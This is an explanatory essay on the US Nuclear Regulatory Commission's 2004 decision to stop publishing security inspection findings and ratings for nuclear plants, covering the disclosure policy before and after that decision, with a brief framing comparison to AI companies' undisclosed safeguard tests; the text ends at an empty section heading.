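# Withheld security inspection findings at US nuclear plants, and what they suggest for AI safeguards

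## How the NRC inspects plant security, and what it published before 2004

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial nuclear power plants. Its inspectors check whether a plant could hold off an armed attack, among other things, and grade the failures they find. In 2004 the NRC stopped publishing the results of these security inspections because it feared they could help an attacker, and it has since released little more than a coarse rating. This raises the question of how much the public can learn from a rating when the reasons for it are secret. Much the same question arises when the companies that build the most capable AI models announce that a model's protections against misuse or theft are adequate but don't publish the supporting tests. The nuclear case is older and allows a before-and-after comparison, because for about four years before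 the change the NRC posted its security grades online alongside its safety grades, with a short account of what had gone wrong.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

According to an NRC staff paper, the agency has judged licensees, the companies it licenses to run plants, through its Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) since 2 April 2000. The NRC's *ROP Framework*, a public outline of the process, divides the work into reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards. (Nuclear regulators use "safeguards" to mean guarding and accounting for nuclear material, which is unrelated to what AI companies mean by the word.) These areas contain seven "cornerstones". Four belong to reactor safety and cover the events that can start an accident, the systems that limit one, the barriers that hold radioactive material in, and emergency preparedness. Two cover radiation doses, one for the public and one for workers.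 The seventh is security, which the NRC earlier called physical protection.

Each cornerstone is assessed on two kinds of evidence, findings and performance indicators. A finding is a more than minor failure by the licensee, recorded by an NRC inspection. A performance indicator is a statistic that the licensee compiles and submits every quarter and NRC inspectors check for accuracy. One safety indicator, for example, is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. The NRC's inspection report *Vermont Yankee* (2002) lists the three indicators that security had in the early years. They covered the fitness-for-duty programme, the screening of personnel, and the security equipment of the "protected area", the guarded zone around the plant.

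Indicators and findings share the same four colours, but the colours do not mean quite the same thing for both.

| Colour | Performance indicator | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Within the expected range | Very low significance |
| White | Outside the expected range, but the plant still meets the cornerstone's objectives | Low to moderate significance |
| Yellow | The plant meets the objectives with a minimal loss of safety margin | Substantial significance |
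| Red | A significant loss of safety margin | High significance |

A Yellow finding therefore sounds much worse than a Yellow indicator. NRC staff assign a finding's colour through their own procedure, the significance determination process.

The NRC then enters the colours into the Action Matrix, a table that sorts reactors into five columns and sets how strongly the agency responds. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) outlines it plainly. Reactors in Column 1 get the ordinary "baseline" inspections, those in Columns 2 and 3 get extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office, and those in Columns 4 and 5 involve the whole agency. At the most serious end, the NRC can order a plant to shut down.

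The NRC intended its responses to be predictable. Under the previous system it relied on fines, which often came long after the violation and cost the licensee much less than the repair. Under the ROP it committed in advance to a specific response for each set of colours, so anyone who could see the published colours could also check whether the NRC was following its own table.

The same structure was in place through 2025. The Commission has since approved changes, and the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 gives 1 July 2026 as the effective date for most of them.

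### Mock attacks and temporary protections

A plant has to defeat only the design basis threat, a hypothetical attacking force that the NRC defines by its characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. The NRC tests this with force-on-force exercises, in which a team playing that force attacks the plant and the plant's own guards respond. The guards must protect a "target set", which the NRC defines as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant damage to the reactor core, or to a loss of coolant that exposes the spent fuel.

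Before the September 2001 attacks, these exercises were part of an Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE). In an autumn 2001 letter, the NRC described an OSRE as a series of aggressive mock attacks meant to find weaknesses so that the licensee could correct them. The exercises were therefore partly intended to produce failures, although a plant that failed repeatedly had a serious security problem.

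A permanent repair can take months. Until then, the licensee uses a compensatory measure, such as an extra guard at the weak spot. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group that has long followed nuclear plant security, a licensee must correct or compensate for a security finding immediately. In comments to the NRC, UCS (2008) concluded that no plant should ever have a weakness that inspectors know about but nobody has corrected or compensated for. Much of the argument over secrecy depends on how far one trusts these temporary measures.

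### What the NRC may not publish, and what it chooses not to

Three classes of protected information come up in this history, and only one of them changed hands in 2004.

Classified information concerns national security and is open only to people with a government clearance. Safeguards Information is unclassified, but a statute protects it because it covers the details of how a plant defends itself. Security-related information is also unclassified, but the NRC withholds it because the agency thinks it could help an attacker.

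Vermont Yankee's *Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation* (2002), a letter of 14 January from the plant's operator to the NRC about mock attacks at the plant, had a public covering page and an attachment that was Safeguards Information. Congress requires the NRC to report on security each year in both classified and unclassified form. For 2025 the agency also put the details of each finding in a separate non-public enclosure, marked as security-related information.

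In a 2004 policy paper, the NRC distinguished Safeguards Information and less restricted security-related information from ordinary engineering and licensing documents. Those ordinary documents could show an adversary how a plant is built or operated, but not how its guards protect it, and the public needs them to judge safety. The NRC withheld Safeguards Information both before and after 2004. That year, it took down the security-related information, which it had previously considered suitable for publication.

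### What anyone could read

The NRC began posting results before the ROP formally started. In August 1999 it published data from 13 plants in a pilot programme. Nextgov's *NRC site shares evaluations of nuclear power plants* (1999) reported that people could look up how well their local plant guarded against "radiological terrorism", and quoted Walter Oliu, who ran the agency's publishing services, as saying the agency was "very concerned with establishing public confidence". The NRC later posted indicators for every operating plant. After the first year, the NRC (2001) listed better transparency towards the public as one of the new process's aims. By then it was updating the results every quarter and sending each plant an assessment letter every six months.

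The main display was a set of summary tables with a row for each reactor and a coloured cell for each indicator or cornerstone. On the current pages, readers could follow links from the tables to a description of a finding and then to the inspection report. An NRC archive page held snapshots of earlier quarters without those links.

The inspection reports had a detailed public section on physical protection. The May 2002 report on Vermont Yankee, published eight months after the attacks, is typical. On 25 and 26 March an inspector watched staff and packages go through the search equipment at peak hours. The inspector also observed tests of the metal detectors, explosives detectors and X-ray machines on the 26th, and two vehicle searches on the 27th. Five supervisors answered questions about how to recognise aberrant behaviour in their staff. The inspector recorded no significant findings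 in either area. The NRC's covering letter listed the kinds of protection that plants had generally added since September 2001, including more patrols, guards and security posts, but said the specific actions were not for public release.

So the NRC distinguished between the kind of measure and its details. UCS reports that while the agency was developing the ROP, around 1999, there was considerable discussion of whether security entries might reveal too much to saboteurs. The conclusion, according to UCS, was that the chosen indicators and the brief descriptions of findings posed no undue risk. UCS took part in developing the ROP, so it was well placed to know, but in 2008 it was also arguing for the NRC to restore everything it had removed.

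### The White indicator at LaSalle

UCS attached two of the summary tables to its comments to show how harmless the old entries were. The first covers performance indicators, with 15 columns for safety and the three for security. UCS wrote that most reactors were Green on every indicator. Kewaunee and Quad Cities Unit 1 had safety indicators at Yellow, and both reactors at LaSalle had a security indicator at White.

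Someone living near LaSalle could learn from that cell that one security statistic had left its expected range and that the plant was still meeting the cornerstone's objectives. The column would have shown which of the three statistics it was, though UCS did not record this in its comments. The method of calculation was not secret either, because NEI (2001), a manual for licensees, set out the data that went into the indicators. Learning of a lapse in personnel screening or fitness for duty would have helped an attacker very little. A poor equipment figure might have been of more interest, but it was one number for the whole site and did not identify a particular fence, camera or door.

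The table almost certainly shows the second quarter of 2000, not the second quarter of 2002, as UCS claimed when it presented the table as proof of what the NRC was content to publish after the September 2001 attacks. The sheet is headed "2Q/2000" and was last modified on 1 April 2002, the first day of the quarter UCS gave. The same sheet, with the same heading and date, appears in the agency's own collection, the NRC's *1Q/2000 ROP Performance Indicators Summary* and the quarters that follow it. According to the archive page, the NRC recreated its snapshots for all quarters before the last one of 2001 in March 2002, which explains why a sheet for 2000 has a 2002 modification date.

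LaSalle's White rating therefore probably dates from more than a year before the attacks. UCS's example still has some force, though in a different form, because half a year after the attacks NRC staff rebuilt an old table, including its security columns, and put it online.

### The shutdown of the website

UCS wrote in its comments that the NRC's website came down in October 2002. The year must be another mistake, because a Federal Register notice gives the date as 11 October 2001, one month after the attacks (NRC, 2001). The site was running again within about a week, the agency's chairman told a campaign group in a letter that November (NRC, 2001), but much of the content took longer to return. The notice, from the end of November, describes how staff were reviewing everything that had been on the site, including more than 50,000 pages of documents, and restoring material piece by piece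 as they cleared it.

According to UCS, the staff reconsidered the earlier question during this review and confirmed that the security indicators and findings gave potential enemies no undue insight into weaknesses, and the security entries returned. The surviving tables are consistent with this account. The security columns were back by the spring of 2002, and a table last modified in December 2002 still has them. But UCS is the only source for the reasoning behind the decision. The Federal Register notice contains no criteria for security pages, and a page can pass a review of that size without much thought. It is safer to rely on what the NRC did, which was to restore the security entries a few months after the September 11 attacks, when it had an obvious occasion to drop them.

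### The Yellow finding at Vermont Yankee

UCS's other example is much stronger because its date is correct and the finding was serious. The table of inspection findings for the third quarter of 2002 gives the worst colour in each cornerstone over the previous four quarters. The two Point Beach reactors had a Red for their mitigating systems and Indian Point Unit 2 had a Yellow. Vermont Yankee had a Yellow in the security column.

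The finding came from an OSRE held between 20 and 23 August 2001, three weeks before the September 11 attacks, and the NRC (2002) described it in a press release of 25 March. The NRC team first worked through attacks on paper, in table-top drills, and found potential weaknesses in the guards' planned response. It then ran four force-on-force drills, two of which confirmed the weaknesses. NRC staff rated the finding Yellow because the weaknesses were "generally predictable, repeatable and indicative of a broad programmatic problem". The licensee took compensatory measures at once and began longer-term improvements. Inspectors judged the security programme sound before they left the site, and later reviews found it satisfactory.

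The licensee disputed the finding's colour at a closed conference in January 2002 and in writing, arguing that the two failed drills were inconclusive because artificial features of the exercise had distorted both outcomes. Hubert Miller, the NRC's regional administrator, conceded that these features "may have had a degree of influence" but said that rerunning the exercises was impractical and that they had worked well enough to confirm what the table-top drills had shown.

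The ROP pages gave a shorter description of the finding. In the two fragments that UCS quotes, the NRC called the area of concern "response strategy weaknesses" and recorded that one of its security specialists had confirmed that the completed compensatory measures were still in place.

From these texts, a neighbour of the plant could learn how serious the problem was, on a scale also used for reactor safety. The neighbour could also learn that the problem lay in the plan for fighting off an attack and affected the whole programme, that the licensee had compensated for the weakness, and that a government inspector had gone back to check. But the neighbour could not judge the dispute over the finding's colour, because that required knowing what happened in the drills, and the NRC withheld the exact nature of the weaknesses as Safeguards Information. Even before 2004, then, the NRC kept part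 of the basis for a grade secret, and the public had to take it on trust.

An attacker reading the same pages would not have found a route into the plant, guard positions, response times, the target set the mock attackers had gone for, or a description of the compensatory measures. UCS argued that the entry revealed no current vulnerability, since even a correct guess about the old weakness would have been useless once the licensee had covered it. That is right only if the compensatory measures worked as well as a finished repair. In March 2002 the longer-term improvements had begun, but the NRC did not report them complete. The entry could also have helped an attacker choose between plants, because a Yellow for a broad weakness in response strategy could have been read as a reason to look harder at Vermont Yankee than at a neighbouring plant rated Green. However, the exercise was already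 seven months old when the colour was announced.

The NRC kept publishing in this way until August 2004, when, according to UCS, the Commission directed its staff to remove the security information from the website. In a revised press release of 13 September, the NRC (2004) said that certain security information formerly part of the ROP would no longer be public. The Vermont Yankee entry stayed in the agency's online archive, where UCS could still read it in 2008.

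## The 2004 decision to stop publishing security findings

The commissioners who head the NRC decided to stop publishing security findings more than four months before they told the public in August 2004. UCS gives the month of the announcement as the date of the decision.

### From a memo to a press release

The earliest trace of the decision is a memo that Nils Diaz, the NRC's chairman, sent to the head of the agency's staff on 10 November 2003. Its subject was the transparency of plant security under the ROP, according to the NRC's *FOIA/PA-2004-0336* (2005), an index of documents that the agency released after a freedom-of-information request. On 5 February 2004 the staff sent the commissioners SECY-04-0020, a policy paper with six options. These ranged from carrying on as the NRC had before September 2001 to taking the Security cornerstone out of the ROP and withholding all security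 information from the public, according to a later staff paper, *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (Reyes, 2006). Reyes does not describe the other four options, which may have included partial or delayed publication.

On 29 March the commissioners ordered the staff to keep the cornerstone but publish nothing from it, a middle course on how to organise the work and the most restrictive one on publication. Inspectors would still inspect and grade plants. The staff also had to devise a separate procedure for deciding how the NRC should respond to security findings, and to write a classified report to Congress on the force-on-force exercises, with a public version that omitted site-specific details.

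The NRC then kept the vote quiet while staff worked out how to implement it. Diaz wrote to state governors on 28 May, apparently about the inspection reports their states would receive. The public found out on 4 August, at a meeting where Roy Zimmerman, the NRC's head of nuclear security, said the agency needed "to blacken some of our processes". CBS News' *Feds Mum On Nuclear Lapses* reported protests from Representative Ed Markey and the consumer group Public Citizen. It also quoted an NRC spokesman, who said the change was unrelated to that week's warnings about terrorists surveying US financial institutions. The vote came four months before the warnings, which supports the spokesman's statement.

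On 13 September the NRC issued a revised press release. It is hard to say exactly what changed, because the NRC has replaced the August text on its website with the word "superseded" and a reference to the new version. Secrecy News (2004), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted a key passage of the August text the day after the announcement, and CBS News quoted Diaz on the "many months" of deliberation. According to Reyes, the August announcement also promised to keep state and local officials and other federal agencies informed. All of this is in the September text too, so the most likely revision is to the passage on freedom-of-information requests.

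In that passage, the NRC promised to review any requested security records, including enforcement records. It expected to withhold whatever could harm public safety or national defence, or help people evade the law. It also wrote that inspection results would no longer be public "upon issuance", which left open the possibility of later release.

### A looser test for withholding

Over the same months the NRC was changing its general test for withholding unclassified information. Since 2002 the staff had withheld a document if it would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". In July 2003 they proposed clarifying the rules so that they could usually release documents about the risks of plant designs. One commissioner disapproved that proposal and withdrew an earlier vote from October 2003, in a vote written on a copy of Travers (2003), *Update on the Withholding from Public Disclosure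 of Sensitive, Unclassified Information*. On 7 May 2004 the Commission lowered the bar for withholding, requiring the staff to withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists in planning or carrying out an attack.

The staff turned this into working guidance in SECY-04-0191, a paper of 19 October. Six days later the NRC shut its online document library for a security review, the second time since the 2001 attacks that it had removed information from public access. All three commissioners approved the guidance (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2004). In an order of 9 November, the commissioners told the staff to reopen the library quickly but to make sure that they removed any remaining questionable documents "this time" (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2004).

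The commissioners ordered the blackout of security findings nearly six weeks before they lowered the threshold for withholding information, so SECY-04-0191 did not cause it. SECY-04-0191 mostly concerns ordinary engineering and licensing documents, but it is consistent with the blackout. The NRC's *Withholding Criteria*, a set of slides on the guidance, includes security material from the ROP among its examples of what to withhold. The security colours had stayed online for two years under the old test, but they would have had trouble passing the new one, since almost any fact about a plant's security could be of some use to an attacker. The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page on its current website, still refers readers to SECY-04-0191.

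### What disappeared, and who still received it

By early 2006, going by Reyes's description and the news reports of August 2004, the public had lost access to:

- the colours and descriptions of security findings, and the inspection reports behind them
- the data for the three security performance indicators
- enforcement actions over security failures
- the schedule of security inspections
- the discussion of security in the NRC's assessment letters and annual public meetings
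- the NRC's manual chapters and procedures for inspecting security.

The NRC also stopped entering security results in the Action Matrix and assessed them separately. A plant's published column in the matrix now reflected only the other six cornerstones, and nobody outside the agency could check whether it was responding to security findings as its own rules required.

The NRC withheld security findings from the second quarter of 2004 onward but left earlier results in its online archive. Public Citizen asked whether the NRC would remove them. Tracy (2004), a letter from the director of the NRC's nuclear security division, replied that it would not, because the information was already in circulation, and its age and the repairs made since "should reduce potential usefulness to possible adversaries". This reasoning is sensible but awkward for the NRC, because it also supports publishing new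 findings after a delay.

Many people outside the NRC continued to receive the findings. The agency promised "pertinent information" to state officials, local police and other federal agencies. The states that Reyes calls "affected" received the security inspection reports themselves. These included any state that had a reactor, had territory inside a reactor's ten-mile emergency zone, or had agreed to send help during an attack. In May 2005 the staff added a step to their new security procedure so that state officials, the Department of Homeland Security and Congress would promptly learn when a plant's performance changed.

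### Why 2004?

Public Citizen also asked what had prompted the change. Tracy's letter refers to the threat since September 2001 and says the NRC had come to see "in hindsight" that much of what it used to publish could help an attacker. It does not identify any event or new intelligence, although it says the staff consult the intelligence agencies on such questions.

The NRC answered letters about the policy that autumn, so UCS overstated its case when it complained that the Commission never publicly gave its reasons. But UCS was right that the agency never explained what had changed since its staff put the security pages back online after the 2001 attacks. There is now better evidence that the staff restored those pages deliberately. The NRC's index of released documents lists several emails from November and December 2001 with the subject "Need your agreement on ROP framework", and a note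 of 14 December to inform the commissioners of plans to restore the ROP pages. One recipient of the emails was a "G. Tracy", presumably the Glenn Tracy who wrote to Public Citizen three years later. The titles do not show whether anyone considered the security columns separately.

UCS suspected that the commissioners wanted to avoid bad press. It wrote that mock attackers had often destroyed every item in a target set before September 2001, and that the NRC was about to restart full-scale exercises. The timing fits this theory. In a letter of October 2004, the NRC (2004) described a pilot programme that began in February 2003, a transitional one that began in February 2004, and a full programme of about 22 exercises a year due to start that November. The order to stop publishing came a month into the transitional programme. But UCS had no document to support its theory, and in the same order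 the commissioners asked for a public report on the results of the exercises. If that report had shown a high national total of failures, it would have embarrassed the NRC even without naming the plants.

### Would a colour help an attacker?

The NRC set out its main argument in October 2004, in a general reply to a large number of letters. It wrote that terrorists could use findings to target the licensees with weaknesses, "even when generalized in a color-coded format" (NRC 2004). Since a colour alone would show which plants were weaker, the NRC reasoned that it had to withhold even the colours.

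A plant's colour rating is only a rough guide to whether its security is weaker than other plants'. Vermont Yankee still had its Yellow a year after the exercise that produced it, so the rating may have been out of date. The other plants' colours were even less informative. Before the 2001 attacks, the NRC ran a force-on-force exercise at each plant only once every eight years, so in a typical year only about one site in eight could receive a finding like Vermont Yankee's. A Green at another plant could have meant a strong guard force or one that nobody had tested for seven years. The NRC has since moved to a three-year cycle, which would make the colours easier to compare fairly between plants, and therefore somewhat more useful to an attacker.

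The ratings could help an attacker even if they were an imperfect guide. Most of the country's 103 reactors were rated Green, so a single Yellow rating stood out, and a broad weakness in a guard force's planning can take a long time to fix.

The NRC published no evidence for the second step. It may have had some in secret, but it did not say so. A group able to fight its way into a nuclear plant would have to learn the details of the plant's defences by watching the plant or from an insider, and knowing a security colour would save it little of that work. *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (SECY-04-0191; Reyes, 2004), an NRC staff paper, makes a related point about ordinary plant documents. How much withholding them hinders attackers, it says, depends on how sophisticated and knowledgeable the attackers are. However, much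 of that material was available elsewhere, unlike the security colours.

Still, the NRC's claim is most plausible about the choice of target. Terrorists who don't mind which plant they attack lose nothing by choosing the one marked Yellow. Because a successful attack could have enormous consequences, even a small increase in risk might be worth avoiding.

Two years later, the staff were less worried about publishing similar information. In his 2006 paper Reyes recommended telling the public which areas of a plant's security had produced findings, and judged that misuse of this information "should not reasonably contribute to exploitation of vulnerabilities". He listed the extra information for terrorists as the proposal's only disadvantage. The recommendation left open whether to publish colours, so it was only a partial reversal. But knowing the area of a weakness seems at least as useful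 to an attacker as knowing its colour, which shows only how serious it is.

The argument doesn't fully support the last step. If the danger is that attackers will pick a plant while it is weak, the NRC could publish the colour once the plant has fixed the weakness. The danger also doesn't explain why the agency withdrew its general inspection guidance, which doesn't distinguish one plant from another. A different argument may justify withdrawing the guidance, since it shows what inspectors look for and perhaps what they overlook.

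In the NRC's defence, it could not have hidden the weaker plants by withholding only the bad colours. If every other plant had a Green, a blank cell would have pointed to a weak plant just as a Yellow would. For current results, the agency had to withhold nearly everything or accept that attackers could pick out the weaker plants.

It also had to weigh the risk against the benefits of publication. The staff acknowledged one benefit in 2006, when they wrote that publicity would give licensees an additional incentive to improve. If that is right, secrecy can also harm security, because weaknesses may last longer when only officials know about them.

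### UCS's dilemma

UCS challenged the argument on different grounds in its 2008 comments, citing the rule that licensees must correct or compensate for a weakness at once. UCS argued that publishing a finding could therefore do harm only if the compensatory measures had "little or no value", in which case the public's only protection would be the attackers' ignorance.

Secrecy can make a partly effective security measure more effective. Posting a guard beside a broken alarm is much better than doing nothing, but the guard may get tired or look the wrong way, and it then helps if nobody outside knows the alarm is broken.

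The NRC's staff took roughly this position in 2006. They proposed to publish nothing about an inspection while an attacker could still exploit a weakness that had only temporary protection. Their examples were serious failures in a plant's plans for responding to an attack or in its systems for detecting intruders. The staff conceded a good deal to UCS here, since they did not think temporary protection alone made it safe to publish the most serious weaknesses. By that standard, the Vermont Yankee finding would probably have stayed secret until inspectors had verified the long-term improvements.

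A better reply, which UCS did not address, is that a weakness repaired at one plant may exist undiscovered at another. The NRC's regulations allowed it to release information about weaknesses after they were corrected, but for this reason an internal guide of September 2005 generally advised against it. UCS's dilemma treats each weakness as belonging to a single plant, but US plants work to the same NRC requirements, and in 2004 one contractor, Wackenhut, supplied the guards at nearly half of them. A flaw in training or tactics could easily have been common to several sites.

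This reply justifies withholding a description of the weakness, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the colour, because an attacker could not learn from "Yellow" what to try at another plant. Even the NRC's brief public description of the Vermont Yankee weakness would not have helped an attacker much. The reply also weakens over time, because the NRC could warn other plants to look for the same flaw. It said in October 2004 that it shared sensitive information with licensees.

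Neither argument gives much reason to withhold a bare colour after a permanent repair, because the plant no longer has the weakness and the colour does not describe it. The best remaining objection is Reyes's 2006 warning that if the NRC released edited inspection reports after repairs, readers could follow a licensee's record over the years and notice wider problems in how it ran its security. An attacker could reasonably guess that a company with a string of bad findings had other weaknesses that inspectors had missed. But the people living near such a company's plants also have the most reason to worry. In August 2005 the commissioners themselves asked the staff whether they could release reports after long-term repairs, although the partial release that followed in 2006 took a different form.

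### Freedom of information and the Milner ruling

The withheld findings were not classified. Tracy called them sensitive unclassified information, exempt from disclosure under "several" exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but did not say which. FOIA lets anyone request a federal agency's records and requires the agency to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Anyone whose request the NRC refuses can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

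The NRC did not need an exemption to stop posting the findings on its website, because exemptions matter only when someone requests information. An internal task force reported in May 2005 that the agency had historically made public more than the law required (Holzle, Reed and colleagues, 2005, *Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*). Commissioner Edward McGaffigan had already written in his vote on SECY-04-0191 that no law obliged the NRC to volunteer sensitive unclassified information, so it should not do so, and that the staff should keep using the exemptions to refuse requests.

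The NRC's September 2004 release hints at which exemptions the agency had in mind. The NRC expected to withhold records that "could assist in the circumvention of law". This resembles the wording of the exemption for law-enforcement records. It also resembles how courts and agencies then read Exemption 2, which covers an agency's internal personnel rules and practices. They had stretched it to include internal records that could help someone break the law without being caught.

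SECY-04-0191 describes another way to withhold information. An NRC regulation already allowed the agency to treat a licensee's information about physical protection much like commercial or financial information, which has its own exemption from disclosure. After the 2001 attacks, the NRC extended this treatment to material it had previously published, including some inspection reports. The commercial exemption fits the colour of a finding only loosely, because it protects information that an agency obtains from someone else, and the colour is the NRC's own judgement.

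In 2011 the Supreme Court ended the broad reading of Exemption 2. A resident of Washington state's Puget Sound area had asked the Navy for maps and data about explosives stored at a local base. The Navy refused, arguing that releasing them would threaten the base and the people nearby. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, the Court ruled 8–1 that Exemption 2 covers only records about employee relations and human resources, according to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Justice Elena Kagan acknowledged in the majority opinion that the ruling "upsets three decades of agency practice", but noted that the government had other ways to protect security information, Courthouse News reported.

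A finding about a plant's guards or fences isn't a human-resources record, so after *Milner* the NRC could no longer use Exemption 2 to withhold it. The Justice Department issued guidance on other ways to protect such information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the main ones as the law-enforcement exemption and the exemption for records that another statute protects. The second would cover Safeguards Information, which the Atomic Energy Act protects, but not the less restricted findings that the NRC withdrew in 2004. The law-enforcement exemption seems more promising for the agency, since a security inspection can lead to enforcement action. It is unclear which exemptions the NRC has relied on for these findings since 2011, and therefore how much the ruling mattered in practice.

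Even after the ruling, the military withheld the maps at the centre of the case. Congress passed a law that let the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information", the military gave the maps that label, and the resident dropped the case after receiving a few other documents.

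## What has been released since 2006: cover letters and a two-level rating

On 14 February 2006, the NRC's staff sent the commissioners ideas for a partial release in a policy paper, SECY-06-0036. Reyes, the agency's executive director, admitted in the paper that withholding the findings had made the NRC's goal of openness hard to meet and had restricted the public's part in regulatory decisions. Groups outside government had complained to the staff about the withholding in "numerous comments". Reyes offered the commissioners four options.

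### The four options of 2006

| Option | What the public would receive | Extra full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No change | Nothing about individual plants | None |
| 2A. A letter without a result | The site, the date and a fixed statement that neither confirms nor denies any deficiencies | None |
| 2B. A letter with a result | The site, the date, whether there were findings, and which areas of security they concerned | 1 |
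| 3. An edited report | The inspection report without its sensitive parts, several months later | 6 |

The first option gave the NRC the tightest control over information. The only drawback Reyes saw was that people might think the agency had balanced openness and secrecy badly.

Under option 2A, the NRC would have stated in every letter that, by the time inspectors left, the plant complied with the security requirements they had checked, and that the agency neither confirmed nor denied finding any deficiencies. A plant with no findings and a plant with a Red finding would have received identical letters. The staff acknowledged that the letter would provide "little to no information" about how well a licensee was doing.

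The staff recommended option 2B, under which the NRC would say whether inspectors had found a deficiency. If they had, it would name the area, such as access control or the response to an attack, and add that the licensee had promptly corrected or compensated for the deficiency and was complying with the requirements before the inspectors left.

Readers can learn from such a letter whether a plant had findings. They learn little from the reassurance that follows, because it is nearly the same for every plant and the NRC could write it about either a finished repair or a temporary one. Readers also would not learn how serious a finding was. The staff said only that they would consider whether to publish more once they had graded the finding.

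The one exception was for serious weaknesses with only temporary protection, where the NRC would publish no letter until inspectors had verified the permanent repair. But a missing letter could itself reveal a problem. Someone who knew that inspectors had visited a plant in March, and who saw no letter by the summer, could guess that they had found a serious weakness. In 2006 the NRC withheld the schedule of security inspections, so outsiders would rarely have known that a letter was due. That protection looks weaker today. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), its manual chapter on assessing plants, requires staff to include security inspections in the inspection plan for roughly the next 24 months, which is part of each plant's annual assessment letter. If the NRC publishes those plans in full, a missing cover letter should be fairly easy to spot. It is unclear whether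 the exception still applies.

### Why the staff rejected edited reports

Option 3 was the staff's answer to the commissioners' August 2005 question about releasing reports after long-term repairs. The reports could have been more specific than the letters. Besides the area of security, they might have named the topic inspected, such as fitness for duty or protection against insiders. But Reyes expected the NRC to black out the paragraph describing the violation.

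He argued against the idea, saying that an edited report would be "limited and of marginal value", that a long series of them could still reveal wider weaknesses, and that the editing would take too much work for a small gain in openness.

The first two reasons are in tension, although both could be true if each report revealed almost nothing but a long series of them revealed more. Reyes acknowledged that people could also use the staff's preferred letters for "rudimentary performance trending" at individual sites. He did not explain why tracking a plant through edited reports was more dangerous than tracking it through prompt letters. The reports would have been somewhat more detailed, but also older, because they would have appeared only after the repairs.

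The argument from workload is better. The staff expected to issue about 160 security inspection reports a year. One extra staff position would add about a day and a half of work per report, mostly for dealing with the public and the press and revising guidance. Six positions would add eight or nine days. The extra work would have given readers a slightly more specific description of where the problem lay.

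None of the options committed the NRC to publishing a finding's colour after a permanent repair, although doing so would have needed almost no editing.

### What the commissioners approved

The commissioners approved the staff's recommendation on 4 April 2006, the date listed for the paper in the NRC's online index, *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2006*. The agency's press release that day did not give each commissioner's vote (NRC, 2006). From then on, the NRC would publish the cover letters of security inspection reports. Each letter would indicate whether inspectors had identified findings and, if so, state that the licensee had corrected or compensated for them.

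The commissioners may have approved slightly less than the staff had proposed. The press release does not mention naming the areas of security in which inspectors had found problems, and it rules out any description of specific issues. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which explains how the agency oversees security, includes a short history of public access that also suggests this. According to this history, the commissioners chose to reveal that an inspection had taken place and had produced findings, but they told the staff to publish only "certain, limited information" about the findings, and the nature of the findings stayed secret.

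According to the same NRC history, no security inspection reports or cover letters were public by August 2004, because the agency had withdrawn them in response to the September 2001 attacks. Yet the public inspection report on Vermont Yankee from May 2002 had a full section on physical protection. The NRC may have withdrawn only the separate security reports, or it may have acted later than its history suggests. Either way, it seems to have withdrawn the cover letters before the 2004 decision and begun releasing them again in 2006.

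The NRC still publishes the cover letters without details of the findings, on its web page *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*, last reviewed in June 2025. That page and the NRC page with the current Action Matrix both attribute the secrecy to the commissioners' order of 9 November 2004 on SECY-04-0191. This is misleading, since the commissioners had already ordered the agency to stop publishing in March 2004.

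### The 2008 consultation

In 2008 the NRC asked for comments on how open it should be about security inspections and assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) replied on 5 September with *Level of Openness and Transparency of Information Associated with NRC Security Inspection* (2008), a twelve-page document that contains its LaSalle and Vermont Yankee examples.

One of UCS's modest requests was that the NRC post its annual security reports within a few days of sending them to Congress. The day before UCS sent its comments, the NRC's website had the report for 2006 but not the newer edition, dated July 2008. The delay had nothing to do with protecting secrets, since the NRC had written that edition for the public.

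The consultation had no clear effect on the NRC's policy. The agency's history of public access does not mention it, and the limits on cover letters stayed in place. The next large change came three years later, and the NRC justified it mainly as a better way to run its inspections.

### Security returns to the Action Matrix

Until 2012 the published columns left out security, and this could mislead a casual reader. In an assessment letter on Indian Point, the NRC (2012) told the operator that Units 2 and 3 had "met all cornerstone objectives" and that all inspection findings were Green. It also wrote that the review did not include security, which it would cover in another letter. There is no sign that Indian Point had a security problem, but a plant with one could have received the same favorable public letter.

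In July 2011 the commissioners approved a staff proposal to put security results back into the matrix. The NRC rewrote its assessment manual on 13 June 2012, and the change took effect on 1 July. The NRC's main reasons, given in a news release on 1 August, were that a combined assessment would give a "holistic representation" of each licensee's performance and that staff could make fuller use of their follow-up inspections. The NRC also promised the public more transparency.

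The new results went online on 6 August and affected eleven reactors: Farley 1 and 2, Fermi, the three at Palo Verde, Prairie Island 1 and 2, Salem 1 and 2, and Hope Creek. All had unresolved security findings that the NRC had identified but never shown in the public matrix.

The NRC also needed a way to display these findings, since it could hardly move a plant into a worse column and leave the security cell blank or green. It chose two levels, green for issues of very low significance and "blue" for everything worse. By September the NRC's *2Q/2012 ROP Inspection Findings Summary* (2012) was using the letters GTG, for "greater than green". The agency never explained at length why it settled on two levels, and said only in its news release that details of security problems would stay secret under existing policy. Most likely, two levels were the least it could publish while still accounting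 for a plant's column.

In 2004 the NRC argued against publishing even the colour of a finding. Eight years later it issued a news release naming the plants, eleven reactors in all, that had unresolved security findings of more than very low significance. The two are difficult to reconcile. "Unresolved" may have meant only that the NRC had not finished its follow-up inspections, so the weaknesses may already have been repaired. But an attacker looking for the weaker plants could have started with that list. The blue label hid how serious each finding was, but that matters much less for choosing a target than which plants have a finding.

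### A letter about Salem and Hope Creek

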